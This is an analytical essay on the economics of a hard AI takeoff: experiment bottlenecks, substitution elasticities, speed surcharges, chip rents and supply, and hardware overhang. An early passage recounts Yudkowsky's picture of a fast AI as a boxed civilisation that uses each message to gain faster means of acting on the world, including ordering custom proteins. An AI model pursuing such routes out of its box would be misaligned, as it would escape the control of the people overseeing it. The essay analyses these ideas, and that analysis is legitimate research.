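Yudkowsky answered that investment would move to whatever was causing the delay. No one can buy faster brains for researchers yet, so there has been little point in building very fast instruments for them. Once thought was fast and cheap, a sensible owner would spend money on faster sensors and robotic arms instead.

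But he saw that this would take time, because building an instrument is much slower than rewriting a program. A small part of a process can set the pace of the whole if everything else has to wait for it. He compared the delay to one in nuclear reactors, where a small share of the neutrons appears late. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were late, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If the other, prompt neutrons alone had sustained the same rate of multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

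Yudkowsky also suggested a way around the delay: an AI that could work out protein structures by thought alone could order custom-made proteins from existing laboratories and use them to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learnt to predict the structures of most proteins accurately, but molecular factories have not followed. Yudkowsky had a far more capable system in mind, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show how much work may remain after solving what looked like the main obstacle. AlphaFold also learnt from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, which fits his point that a fast mind could get a great deal out of existing data.

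Yudkowsky imagined the fast AI as a civilisation shut in a box with a slow internet connection, using every message to get a faster way of acting on the world. He thought its waits might not seem long to people outside. That may be true if the AI's first few orders bring it much better tools. But if each order takes a month to arrive and brings a modest improvement, the waits add up to years.

#### Experiments that run on computers

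AI research should be one of the easier cases, because most of its experiments are computer programs. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments at night and read the results in the morning. It sees Ultrafast shortening this cycle enough to fit several rounds into a working day. The model also shortens the work around an experiment by searching for information, querying data and summarising what it finds.

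OpenAI gives no timings, and the gain must depend on how long the experiments take. Suppose a round of experiments takes four hours to prepare and analyse and two hours to run. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the round from six hours to 2.4, so three rounds fit into an eight-hour day. If the experiments take ten hours to run, the round falls only from 14 hours to 10.4, and the researchers still read the results the next morning. Some experiments consist of running a language model and grading its answers, and a faster service could speed those up directly, though it would not shorten a training run.

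Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore expect AI to help more where checking an idea takes little time and computing power. A program meant to make inference more efficient can be tested within minutes, while a new model architecture may need a large training run before anyone knows whether it is better. They also warn that the problems that are quick to test can run out. If a piece of software already uses its chip at 50 per cent efficiency, no amount of thought will make it more than twice as fast. So an AGI might produce a burst of results soon after its speed-up and then slow down, because the remaining problems take longer to test.

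### One fast researcher or ten ordinary ones

For research that comes in a long sequence of steps, the owners of an AGI should use their hardware to run one fast system rather than ten copies. Yudkowsky called the relevant resource "serial causal depth", meaning how many events can happen one after another. He quoted a software industry saying that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or transistors before someone had discovered electricity.

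Yudkowsky's example from business was the chip maker Intel, which at the time spent about 17 per cent of its sales on research and development. Doubling its research staff would have been expensive but possible. Since Intel had not done so, he inferred that the company did not expect twice the researchers to produce new chips twice as fast. This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, pointed out that Intel might be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere. A company may also find it hard to hire that many good engineers, a problem that owners who can copy their best AGI would not have.

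Copies of an AGI would still get in each other's way. Two of them may pursue the same idea without knowing it, or one may finish a piece of work that another's result has just made useless. Avoiding this takes messages and meetings, which use up time that could have gone on research. Economists represent the loss with an exponent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes progress in AI by

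*Ȧ* = *δR*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it improves, *R* is the amount of research going on at once, *δ* is a constant, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The exponent *λ*, which is at most one, reflects the penalty for working in parallel. If *λ* were 0.7, ten times as many researchers would multiply the rate of progress by 10^0.7, or about five.

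This penalty does not apply to speed. If every part of the research ran ten times as fast, including the experiments, the same events would happen in the same order in a tenth of the time, so *Ȧ* would rise tenfold whatever the value of *λ*. With *λ* at 0.7, a tenfold speed-up would make *Ȧ* about twice as high as ten times the staff would.

This advantage shrinks when only the thinking gets faster. In the project with twenty rounds, the fast AGI needed 64 days. Ten ordinary copies that together did the thinking five times as fast as one would need 68. Copies are also easier to provide, because they avoid the limits on how much extra chips can speed up a single system. If a project is mostly waiting, its owners might as well run copies.

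The size of the penalty in AI research is unknown. Tadepalli's data can't separate *λ* from the other quantities in the equation. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes a similar exponent but leaves estimating it for later work.

As with Vinge's sped-up dog, neither speed nor numbers make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli objects to economic models in which enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

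### Whether thought can replace experiments

An AI company with more researchers than computing power can ask them to plan more carefully, test ideas on small models and run only the most promising experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how far one input can replace another in this way. If the price of labour rises by one per cent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs raises the ratio of computing power to labour by *σ* per cent. When *σ* is above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below one, the scarcer input eventually limits output.

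Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort *F*, made from computing power *K* for experiments and research labour *L*:

*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

The weight *γ* sets the relative importance of labour and *K*. Suppose the two start in balance with equal weight, AGIs do all the labour, and their speed rises while *K* stays the same.

| Elasticity *σ* | Gain in research effort at 10× speed | Gain at 100× speed | Limit at infinite speed |
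|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× | no limit |

Even in the last row, tenfold speed yields much less than a tenfold gain, because the computing power for experiments has not grown. When the value is below one, the gain soon stops. Knowing this value could therefore settle much of the dispute over premise 3, at least for AI research.

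#### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to find that number in the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 yearly observations. They then compared the ratio of computing power to staff with the ratio of wages to chip prices. If *w* is the wage, *r* the price of computing power and *H* the number of human staff, the formula above implies that

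ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

so *σ* is the slope of the line that best fits the data. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The slope came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this reading, researchers and computing power can replace each other quite easily.

For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments at the scale of each company's largest models, by dividing its research computing power by the power it used for training. They did this because researchers in 2024 may have learned little about building the largest models from a small test model, however useful it would have been in 2016. Experiments at this scale became more expensive faster than staff did, because the models grew so quickly, but the companies did not respond by shifting their spending towards staff. The estimate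 of *σ* was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, faster thought doesn't speed up progress without more experiments.

The contrast held in most of the checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gave estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49 and −0.77, though the first has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be one. Calculating the price of computing power differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line of one, so the case for easy substitution depends partly on how computing power is priced.

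The figures for research computing power are even less reliable. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs, although the two estimates may define research and training differently.

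An error in the ratio would do little harm if it were the same every year, but one that changed over time could distort both estimates, especially the second. Dividing research computing by training computing always gives one third, so Whitfill and Wu in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Both estimates also come from a period when human staff did nearly all the thinking and their numbers grew over years. A tenfold jump in the speed of thought would be far outside the data. The companies might discover ways of learning from small experiments that had never been worth anyone's time, or they might use up the good ones within a month.

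#### What later work adds

Cunningham and colleagues regard these findings as inconclusive and do not offer a new value of *σ*. They show how to use a company's accounts to estimate the effect of a small change in an input. If the company spends its money sensibly, the share of spending that goes on an input indicates how much a little more of it would help. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. By that measure, ten per cent more research labour would yield roughly three per cent more research effort. If the share stayed at a third as labour grew, which is the case when *σ* = 1, ten times the labour would yield 2.2 times the effort.

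Cunningham and colleagues calibrate their model for a related question, how much AI research speeds up as AI models improve. They measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and spreading that gain over the 16 points between two of the company's models gives 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, since people tend to overestimate such gains. They add that research output usually grows by less than researchers' productivity, because labour is only one input.

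In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of this work's authors call its calibration "very loose". They think shortages of experiments and computing power are possible but don't find the evidence for them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reading of the data, but it leaves premise 3 without much support of its own, since nobody has shown that the shortages would be mild.

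An experiment could give better evidence than old accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI labour would make this cheaper than hiring people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. With Ultrafast, a company could now run a closely related test by giving some teams the fast model and others the standard one, with the same budget for experiments, and measuring how much sooner the first group finished.

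#### Work that only people do

Research also involves different kinds of labour, and people may still do some of it after an AGI exists. When OpenAI uses Ultrafast to deal with failures in its systems, the model reads logs and helps prepare a fix, but engineers remain responsible for judgement and deployment. If a person has to approve each change, the time this takes soon limits how much a faster model can speed up the work.

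Tadepalli's formula limits research capacity to (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*)) times that of the human staff alone, however fast or numerous the machines are. Here *α* is the share of research tasks that machines can do, and *σ* is now the ease with which one kind of task can stand in for another. With *σ* at his preferred value of 0.61, the limit is a factor of about 6 if machines can do half of the tasks and about 370 if they can do nine tenths. If tasks can't stand in for each other at all, the factors fall to 2 and 10.

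By definition, an AGI can do almost any intellectual task, so this limit would come mainly from physical work and from decisions that people choose to keep. If people kept few decisions, the limit would have little effect. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so we can't use his formula to determine whether those shortages would limit progress first.

#### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

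The calculations so far have held the computing power for experiments constant, but speeding up an AGI may reduce it, because a chip can't run the AGI and an experiment at the same time. The two uses already compete. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at one per cent or less, so the first increases can't have taken much away from experiments, but later ones would.

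Suppose a company uses 5 per cent of its chips to run AGI researchers and 95 per cent for their experiments. To make the researchers ten times as fast, it needs at least 50 per cent of its chips, even if speed rises in full proportion to hardware. That cuts the computing power left for experiments by almost half. With the equal weights used in the table, research effort would rise to 4.1 times its former level if *σ* is 2.58, and to 2.3 times if *σ* is one. If thought can't replace experiments at all, research would slow to about half its former pace. A company that already used 10 per cent of its chips for thinking would have to stop its experiments to get the same tenfold speedup.

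Buying more chips would avoid the loss, but the owners would still have to divide the new chips between running experiments and making the AGI think faster. If experiments were already limiting the research, the owners would gain more by running extra experiments and leaving the AGI's speed unchanged.

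## What the hardware would cost when AGI arrives

Premise 4 requires the owners to get the extra hardware within weeks or months, at a price someone will pay. Whether they can depends on what the AGI costs to run at an ordinary pace and how much more each thought costs when the AGI thinks faster.

### The bill for one fast mind

Let *c* be the hourly hardware cost of one AGI at human pace, meaning that it gets through as much thought in an hour as a skilled person does. The owners want it to run *k* times as fast. Let *m* be the surcharge, or how many times as much the same thought costs at the higher speed. Two different costs follow:

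- An hour's worth of human thought costs *mc*.
- An hour on the clock costs *kmc*, because the AGI does *k* hours' worth of thinking in it.

With no surcharge for speed, running an AGI ten times faster costs ten times as much per hour but produces ten times as much thinking. The cost of a given amount of thinking rises only if there is a surcharge.

Nobody knows *c* for an AGI. The table below takes three guesses, a tenfold speed-up and a surcharge of two.

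| Cost per hour at human pace | Cost of an hour's worth of thought at 10× speed | Cost per clock hour | Cost per year, running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | $80 | $0.7 million |
| $100 | $200 | $2,000 | $17.5 million |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $175 million |

In that year the AGI does 87,600 hours of thinking, the same as 44 researchers each working 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, those researchers would cost $8.8 million. The AGI in the first row costs far less than that, the one in the second row costs twice as much, and the one in the third costs twenty times as much.

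An AGI can be worth speeding up even when people are cheaper, because nobody can hire a person who thinks ten times as fast. The owners' real alternative is to run the same AGI at its ordinary pace and wait. If a project needs *H* hours of thought, speed adds (*m* − 1)*cH* to its cost and brings the result forward by *H*(1 − 1/*k*) hours. So buying speed pays if each hour saved is worth more than

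(*m* − 1)*c* / (1 − 1/*k*)

This comes to $111 for the AGI in the second row. For the one in the third row, it is $1,111, or $5,556 if the surcharge is six instead of two. If a product is expected to earn a billion dollars a year, releasing it an hour sooner is worth about $114,000, so a company in a hurry would pay any of these prices. A university department working on a problem with no deadline might not pay even the lowest of them.

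Slow experiments don't change this condition as long as the owners pay only while the AGI is thinking. If they reserve chips for a whole project, they also pay while the AGI waits for results. In the earlier example of twenty rounds of thought and experiment, the fast AGI thought for four days out of 64, so its owners would pay for sixteen days of hardware for every day they used, unless they ran other work on the chips during the waits.

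### Fast mode in dollars per hour

Anthropic charges more for fast mode, which runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the speed. When it launched in February 2026, a million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 cost $150 in fast mode, six times the standard price of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By May, fast mode for Opus 4.8 cost twice the standard price. Anthropic now charges $40 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5 in fast mode, which is also twice the standard price.

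To turn these into hourly costs, suppose the standard service produces 50 tokens per second, or 180,000 an hour. Fast mode then produces up to 450,000 an hour.

| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Standard cost per hour | Fast cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | $4.50 | $67.50 |
| Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | $4.50 | $22.50 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | $40 | $3.60 | $18.00 |

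A customer who switches Opus 5.5 to fast mode pays five times as much per hour and twice as much per token. By the condition above, fast mode is worth using if an hour saved is worth more than $6. The threshold for Opus 4.6 at launch was $37.50. An engineer who costs $100 an hour and has nothing to do until the model answers should therefore use fast mode in either case.

Anthropic similarly advises its customers to use fast mode for live debugging and quick revisions, where someone is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks that run unattended. A year of research is a long unattended task, but an AGI's owners might still be waiting for the results.

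These hourly figures leave out the cost of the text a model reads, which is $8 per million tokens in fast mode on Opus 5.5. Software agents often read much more than they write. Switching to fast mode partway through a conversation also costs money, because the customer pays the fast price for the whole conversation so far. With half a million tokens already in the conversation, the switch cost $5 on Opus 4.8. The owners of an AGI with a long working memory would pay a similar charge each time they moved it to different machines, unless they could copy its stored information across.

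List prices are also a poor guide to costs. When Anthropic introduced fast mode on Opus 4.8 at $50, it kept charging $150 for it on Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The newer model may have been cheaper to speed up, or Anthropic may have changed its mind about what customers would pay. Companies also limit how much fast service customers can use. Fast mode has its own usage limits, and requests that exceed them have to wait or run at standard speed. OpenAI planned to admit more customers to Ultrafast, its service with up to 14 times the standard speed, only as capacity grew. It gave no price when it previewed the service, so there is no public price for the larger speed-up, which is the one that matters for a hard takeoff.

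### How steeply the price of speed rises

Erdil's analysis estimates costs independently of what a company chooses to charge. By his simple formula, chips spend about twice as long on messages as on reading weights when a model uses the number of chips that makes it fastest. They do useful work only a third of the time, so a token costs about three times as much as it has to. If the formula were complete, an owner could always run a model at top speed for about three times the minimum cost.

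Erdil calls this result unrealistic because the simple formula assumes that the links between chips can carry unlimited data. In practice, every chain of thought in a batch adds data to each message between chips. To keep the messages short, a fast service has to run few chains at once, so fewer customers share the cost of each read of the weights.

His fuller model accounts for this. He calculated the cost of a million tokens on the economical setups described earlier, assuming an H100 rents for $2 per hour. For the fastest setups, the cost can be calculated from the speed and the number of chips.

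| Model | Cost per million tokens, economical setup | Cost per million tokens, fastest setup | Gain in speed | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $1.10 | $36 | 1.9× | 33× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $1.31 | $219 | 2.0× | 170× |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.27 | $71 | 1.8× | 260× |
| GPT-4 | $4.53 | $2,400 | 1.7× | 530× |

These surcharges apply at the end of each curve. A provider that accepted a slightly lower speed could serve several chains at once and divide the bill among them. Even so, the surcharges show that extra money buys little speed once a system is close to the limit of its hardware. Opus 5.5 offers 2.5 times the speed for a surcharge of two, which suggests that its standard service runs well below that limit or that its fast mode also uses some other technique.

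Erdil also used the 2024 market to estimate how much customers valued speed. The speeds on sale made sense if a token's value rose with about the cube of its delivery speed, so that a token delivered twice as fast was worth eight times as much. This can't hold at every speed, because 2.5 times the speed would then be worth almost 16 times the price, and nobody would buy Opus at standard speed. People who read answers as they appear may well value the difference between 20 and 40 tokens per second that highly, but the same difference is worth much less for a program running overnight.

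#### What Hanson expected for brain emulations

Hanson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his book *The Age of Em*. An "em" is an emulation, a program that copies how a particular person's brain works, cell by cell. In the chapter *Scales*, he argues that the cost of running an em should be nearly proportional to its speed over a very wide range, which would keep the surcharge close to one. He calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed.

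Hanson bases his estimate of the top cheap speed on how fast signals travel and how fast components react. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres per second and through circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times as fast. Real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. Even if a program needed 10,000 such switches to work out whether a neuron fires, the em could run about a million times as fast as a person. Hanson adds that expensive energy or cooling would lower the figure.

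Above that range, he wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias, each further one per cent of speed adds more than one per cent to the cost, and the premium grows without limit as the em approaches the fastest speed possible, perhaps a billion times human. Very slow ems also cost extra for the thinking they do, because their minds take up memory even while they barely think. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains this with two ems, Anna and Ben. Anna runs twice as fast as Ben and needs twice the computing power, but about the same amount of memory. If computing costs *a* per hour's worth of thought and memory costs *b* per clock hour, an hour's worth of thought at *k* times human speed costs *a* + *b*/*k*. With *a* at $90 and *b* at $10, the price falls from $100 at human speed to $91 at ten times human speed.

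Hanson and Erdil disagree so much partly because they start from different hardware. An em running at human speed uses a tiny fraction of its electronics' potential, with the work spread over billions of slow simulated cells, while a language model on H100s is already within a factor of two or so of its top speed. Hanson also assumes that future machines will have memory that can supply all those cells at full speed. The wafer-sized chips described earlier are closer to the machines he assumes than the H100 is, which may be why they offer much larger gains in speed.

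The other reason is that copies of a language model share each reading of the weights, so speeding up one copy means giving up the savings from sharing. Ems have no such savings to lose, because each has its own mind, and a slow em leaves the hardware that holds its mind mostly idle. An AGI that learnt from its work by changing its own weights would resemble an em in this respect. By Erdil's simple formula, one chain of Llama 3 70B running alone costs about $25 per million tokens on four H100s and about $61 on 26 H100s, where it runs 2.6 times as fast. The price rises by a factor of only about 2.5, but the starting price is dozens of times what it would be if many chains shared the chips. Such an AGI would therefore be expensive to run at any speed, though speeding it up would raise the price by a comparatively small factor.

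On his blog, Hanson also listed reasons why someone would pay for a faster em. Speed is attractive when a project would otherwise take much of the economy's doubling time, or when competitors are working on the same thing. It also helps when two tasks need close coordination, because one fast em can do both without having to explain either task to another em. He thought a single very fast em might write all of a large, intricate program. The same reasons would apply to an AGI, and they favour using fast copies for a few central tasks and ordinary copies for the rest.

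### Three ways to get the chips

The quickest way to get more hardware is to reassign chips the company already owns. A company with 100,000 suitable chips that runs its AGI on 1,000 of them can raise that to 10,000 by taking 9,000 from customers and other experiments. If the software already runs on those machines, the move might take hours or days. The company loses the work those chips would otherwise have done, but it doesn't need a seller to agree. Reassignment only helps if the chips are the right kind. If the AGI already runs as fast as ordinary chips allow, a company without wafers can't speed it up this way.

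Renting or buying hardware that exists elsewhere can take days or many months, depending on the market. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, described an extreme shortage in March 2026. On-demand capacity was sold out for every type of AI chip. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or similar chips, half of the providers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An AGI that arrived that spring would have had to wait about half a year for more hardware, unless its owners could outbid another customer or take over a lease.

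By late November the market had changed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply", and NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays the same reporting in Chinese, said that sellers were offering faster delivery and lower prices to clear stock. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 per cent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* added that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented capacity. An AGI that arrived then could have obtained chips much sooner.

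The third way, having new chips made, is the slowest. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) cites an unnamed research note from June that put the wait for a thousand chips at 12 to 15 months. That is thin evidence, and the wait has probably shortened since. Installing the machines is relatively quick. Nvidia's largest customers took about a month to bring its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

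Chip production is growing fast but can't increase suddenly. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 110 per cent in a year. Even if the number of chips grew at that rate, a tenfold rise in yearly output would take about three years. Nvidia has committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, and expects to fulfil $203 billion of this in its next financial year. Its suppliers have therefore promised much of their output in advance, and even a well-funded new buyer would have to persuade an earlier customer to give up its place in the queue. Building more factories would take even longer.

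#### Memory and electricity

At times, a shortage of memory chips has delayed AI hardware more than a shortage of processors has. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of memory to reach about four and five times their levels a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra memory cost them, and some operators postponed or abandoned new data centres because expected profits had shrunk, which left fewer AI processors for rent. Multi-year agreements to buy memory account for most of Nvidia's latest increase in supply commitments.

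A signed order doesn't always fix the price either. Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that when equipment was ready for delivery, server makers have asked for 25 to 30 per cent, and sometimes 45 per cent, more than the agreed price. The buyers, including large trading firms, kept accepting because they considered computing power strategically valuable.

New chips also need electricity and buildings. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to house the AI servers that manufacturers expect to ship. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a 50-megawatt cluster runs about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so 60 gigawatts would supply some 29 million. One AGI on 10,000 such chips would need about 21 megawatts, less than half the power of a cluster that AI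 companies now lease in a single contract. Electricity would therefore hardly limit the first fast AGI, though it could limit the hundredth or thousandth. Political opposition may also cause delays. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* describes growing hostility to data centres in the United States, where a number of Democratic legislators have proposed limiting where companies can build them or halting construction.

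### What a chip cost in late 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rent at $2.95 on 28 November. The chip was several years old, and buyers would normally expect its rent to fall as better ones came out. Rents for newer chips rose more. The rent for Nvidia's B200, for example, rose 120 per cent between January and late October 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

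Rents then began to fall. According to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), renting an Nvidia B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 some weeks later. One cause was a new American rule against supplying Chinese firms through data centres in South-East Asia, which left operators there with machines to offer to Americans. NOWnews reports that rents on some multi-year contracts fell by 30 to 40 per cent. SpaceX, which rents out part of its large AI data centres, cut its price for chips of the same generation from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. World Journal nevertheless notes that the main rent indices stayed fairly stable into December, so capacity may have been poorly distributed among firms rather than excessive.

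All of these figures are rough, because companies negotiate most contracts in private. EconoTimes put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, about 50% more than the index that had it at $7.19. For the older H100, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also found a gap in October, between actual deals at $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

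At $7.19 an hour each, 1,000 B300s cost $63 million a year and 10,000 cost $630 million. At $10.85 an hour, 10,000 would cost about $950 million a year. A leading AI company could afford either number of chips for a system that did useful research at ten times human speed, though it would have to give up something else. Investors have become more cautious. World Journal cites a report that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and still had difficulty raising it.

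### Cheaper models and an expensive first AGI

Chip rents have risen, but the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Much of that fall can come from the model alone. By Erdil's figures, on the same H100s at the same rent, a million tokens cost $4.53 from GPT-4, released in March 2023, and $1.10 from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model released less than two years later. DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, and each weight takes half as much memory as in Erdil's version of GPT-4.

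Engineers can also lower the cost of running an existing model. In Erdil's model of Llama 3 70B, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 cuts the cost of a million tokens from 70 cents to 37, and using 4 bits cuts it to 23. Speculative decoding makes the same model about two thirds faster at the same cost per token. Better chips lower the cost further if their rents rise more slowly than their performance. Customers' prices have fallen too. At standard speed, Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than the older Opus 4.6.

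AGI will probably be cheap some years after the first one is built, but these savings come after someone has found a way to reach a given level of performance. The first AGI will be the first system to reach AGI-level performance by any method, and its makers won't wait for a cheap method if an expensive one works. If performance rises with spending, the first company to reach AGI is likely to be one willing to spend a lot on each answer.

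The programming experiment described earlier shows how that could happen. At the standard price of Opus 5.5, a single attempt of 60,000 tokens would cost $1.20, while the full procedure with sixteen threads, which solved nearly twice as many problems, would cost $152. If an AGI needed the full procedure to reach human quality, each problem would cost more than a hundred times as much as a single attempt.

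A long memory also costs money. Erdil estimated that for Mistral Large 2 with 100,000 earlier tokens, rereading the stored information costs at least $6.06 per million new tokens. At November 2026 rental prices for H100s, that would be nearly $9. A researcher's working knowledge of a project may fill far more than 100,000 tokens. More compact storage like DeepSeek-V3's could remove much of this cost, but the designers of the first AGI may not have had time to find a version that suits it.

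A high starting cost makes the hardware argument's conditions harder to meet, but it doesn't refute the argument. If an AGI costs $1,000 an hour to run at human speed, and running it faster doubles the cost of the same work, its owners could run one at ten times human speed for $175 million a year. A hundred would cost $17.5 billion a year. If the owners waited two years and the price fell to a quarter of its starting level, as it did between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, a hundred would cost about $4.4 billion a year. But waiting would slow the takeoff, and the saving would come from better models and software, which the argument is supposed not to need.

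### What a tenfold rise in demand would do

All these calculations assume that buying more chips doesn't raise their price. That is reasonable for a single AGI, because an owner who goes from 1,000 chips to 10,000 adds very little to worldwide demand, but not if many companies want AGIs at once or one company wants to speed up thousands of copies.

Suppose the demand for chips suddenly becomes ten times as large at every price. The price then has to rise until buyers want no more than there is. If buyers cut their use by *ε* per cent when the price rises by one per cent, and sellers find *η* per cent more chips, the price rises by a factor of

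10^(1/(*ε* + *η*))

In the first weeks hardly anyone can supply more, so *η* is close to zero. The price then rises tenfold if *ε* is one, and a hundredfold if *ε* is 0.5. If sellers can later supply more, and *ε* and *η* are both one, the price rises only about threefold. The formula is too simple to be trusted over such a large change, but it shows why a shortage could be severe at first and milder later.

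The evidence on *ε* is thin. SemiAnalysis argued that demand was "relatively inelastic", because companies got back five to ten times what they spent on AI tools and so had little reason to cut back when rents rose. World Journal cites data showing that AI use did not rise in proportion as token prices fell, which also suggests a low *ε*, at least among current customers. But Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* describes firms whose bills keep rising even though each token costs less, because they use so many more. Some of that growth comes from new products and programs that run all day, and would have happened even if prices had stayed the same.

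China is a small example of how scarcity can raise prices. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of B300s that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million in one month of 2026, more than four and a half times the ordinary price. Part of the difference must pay for the risk of smuggling, so the increase overstates the effect of scarcity alone.

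The value of an AGI's work also sets a rough ceiling on the price of its hardware. A company that uses an AGI to do work worth $100 an hour won't pay more than $100 an hour for the chips. If one AGI at human pace occupies ten chips, the company will pay up to $10 an hour for each, which is close to the rent of a B200 today. If better software lets the AGI run on a single chip, the company will pay up to $100 an hour for that chip. Chip rents could rise about tenfold because each AGI needed fewer chips. They would fall again once there were enough chips to do all the work worth that much. The ceiling is higher for a fast AGI working on something urgent, so its owners could outbid people who wanted copies running at human pace.

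Higher rents would mostly hurt those who still had to find chips. A company that owns its machines, or has leased them for four or five years as many AI laboratories do, pays no more when the market price jumps. It might be tempted to rent them out, and it forgoes that income if it doesn't, but it can use them to speed up its own AGI as soon as it decides to. If everyone else had to compete for the remaining chips, it might be the only company able to do this.

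## The jump from hardware that already exists

If a company's first AGI needs only a small part of the chips the company already owns, the company can run many copies of it, or a faster version, within days of finishing it. The company doesn't have to wait for a factory to make more chips or outbid other buyers for them. The size of the jump depends on how much suitable hardware exists then, and on whether earlier AI systems already make full use of it.

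### What counts as an overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. Once the first such system appears, there are probably soon many. If the software instead comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI is very expensive and remains rare.

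If the owners can quickly get hold of *H* chips and one AGI needs *h* of them to work at human pace, they can run *H*/*h* AGIs at that pace. When this ratio is close to one, they have no chips to spare. When it is 1,000, they can go from one AGI to a thousand as soon as they have copied the software onto the other chips.

*H* can include chips that are busy with other work, as long as their owners can stop that work. But it includes only chips that can run the AGI at a useful speed, which rules out most of the world's computers. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, for example, the programmer John Carmack considered spreading an AGI over a million mobile phones instead of a thousand AI chips in one building. He thought slow connections might leave it running at a thousandth of the speed.

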